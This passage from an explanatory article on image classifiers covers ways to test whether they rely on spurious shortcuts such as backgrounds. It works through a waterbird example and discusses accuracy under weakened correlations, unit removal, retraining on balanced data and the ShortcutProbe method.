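The crossed images show what a few units do, but other parts of the model may rely on the same shortcut. The fourth test is therefore to evaluate the whole model on data where the suspected link is weaker or reversed. The table shows how the accuracy of two imaginary classifiers changes with the share of birds on their usual background.

| Birds on their usual background | Uses only the background | Uses only the shape, with 10% errors |
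|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% |

The background classifier scores higher in ordinary testing but fails once the link between background and label is removed. Reversing the link makes the difference clearer. Most real networks fall between these two classifiers, and how far their scores drop from one row to the next shows how much they rely on the background.

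Only the background should change between the two sets of images. If the new photographs are also darker or come from another country, a fall in accuracy could have nothing to do with the background. A stable score can be equally uninformative if the new data preserve the suspected link, for example if the images come from another camera but waterbirds still appear on water.

Researchers can test whether the decisive units are responsible for the shortcut by removing them and repeating the comparison. If they are, the gap between matched and mismatched backgrounds should shrink. In the skin-lesion network, removing the units that focused most on the colour patch hardly changed the gap.

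Testing for memorisation requires a different comparison, between training images and new images with the same combination of bird and background. Units that hold memorised exceptions should matter mainly for the training images. New images are necessary because a network that has only memorised its exceptions may pass a test that reuses them.

### Retraining on balanced data

The last test is to retrain the classifier on equal numbers of images from each group and see whether it still uses the set. It helps to retrain only the last layer, because the hidden units then still detect the same features. If the whole network were retrained, a unit that detected water might start to detect something else, and the test would no longer compare reliance on the same feature.

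When the groups are balanced to equal size, the invented unit from the crossed table has an average activation of (0.2 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 0.6 for waterbirds and (0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.5 for landbirds. Balancing reduces the gap from 0.82 to 0.10 without changing the unit, so the unit alone is now a poor guide to the label.

If the new classifier ignores the unit and does well on every group, the task does not require it. The unit may still be a bird detector, because a penalty on the weights can lead the classifier to drop a unit that duplicates another. Repeating the retraining on several balanced samples would show whether the classifier drops the unit each time.

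If the retrained classifier still uses the unit, the sign of its weight matters. A water detector that now counts against "waterbird" is probably cancelling background information from other units. If so, removing it from the retrained classifier should make the classifier rely more on the background. A unit that is still in use is more likely to be a core feature if it also followed the bird in the crossed images.

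Balancing the data can only remove correlations that the researchers balanced. Retraining can also introduce a new shortcut, as it may have done with the pasted colour patches.

### Shortcuts nobody has thought to test for

Three of the five tests require someone to suspect a particular feature. In the other two, the model's mistakes can provide clues. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for what a network detects in all the images it assigns to one class, including those it gets wrong. If landbirds that the network classifies as waterbirds share a strong signal with real waterbirds, that signal may well be something other than the shape of the bird.

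The method searches the last hidden layer for a small number of directions that lead the classifier to the same answer for both groups of images. It then retrains the classifier so that these directions no longer predict the label. Nobody has to name the shortcut in advance, which helps when the shortcut is subtle, such as the values of a few pixels.

The shared signal could still be a core feature. Some landbirds resemble waterbirds, and a reasonable classifier might confuse them because of their shape. Researchers also have to choose the number of directions, and Zheng and colleagues warn that too few can miss a shortcut while too many can include irrelevant information. Researchers are best off treating the result as a list of suspected shortcuts, which they can examine and then test with crossed images.

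The search also depends on informative mistakes, so it uses held-out images, as NeuronTune does. But if the same shortcut points to the right answer in every held-out image, the network will make few mistakes that reveal it. For example, models for detecting pneumonia relied on metal tokens that appeared in chest X-rays and differed between hospitals. Testing on new patients from the same hospitals, however many, would probably not have exposed the problem, but X-rays from a hospital with different tokens could have.
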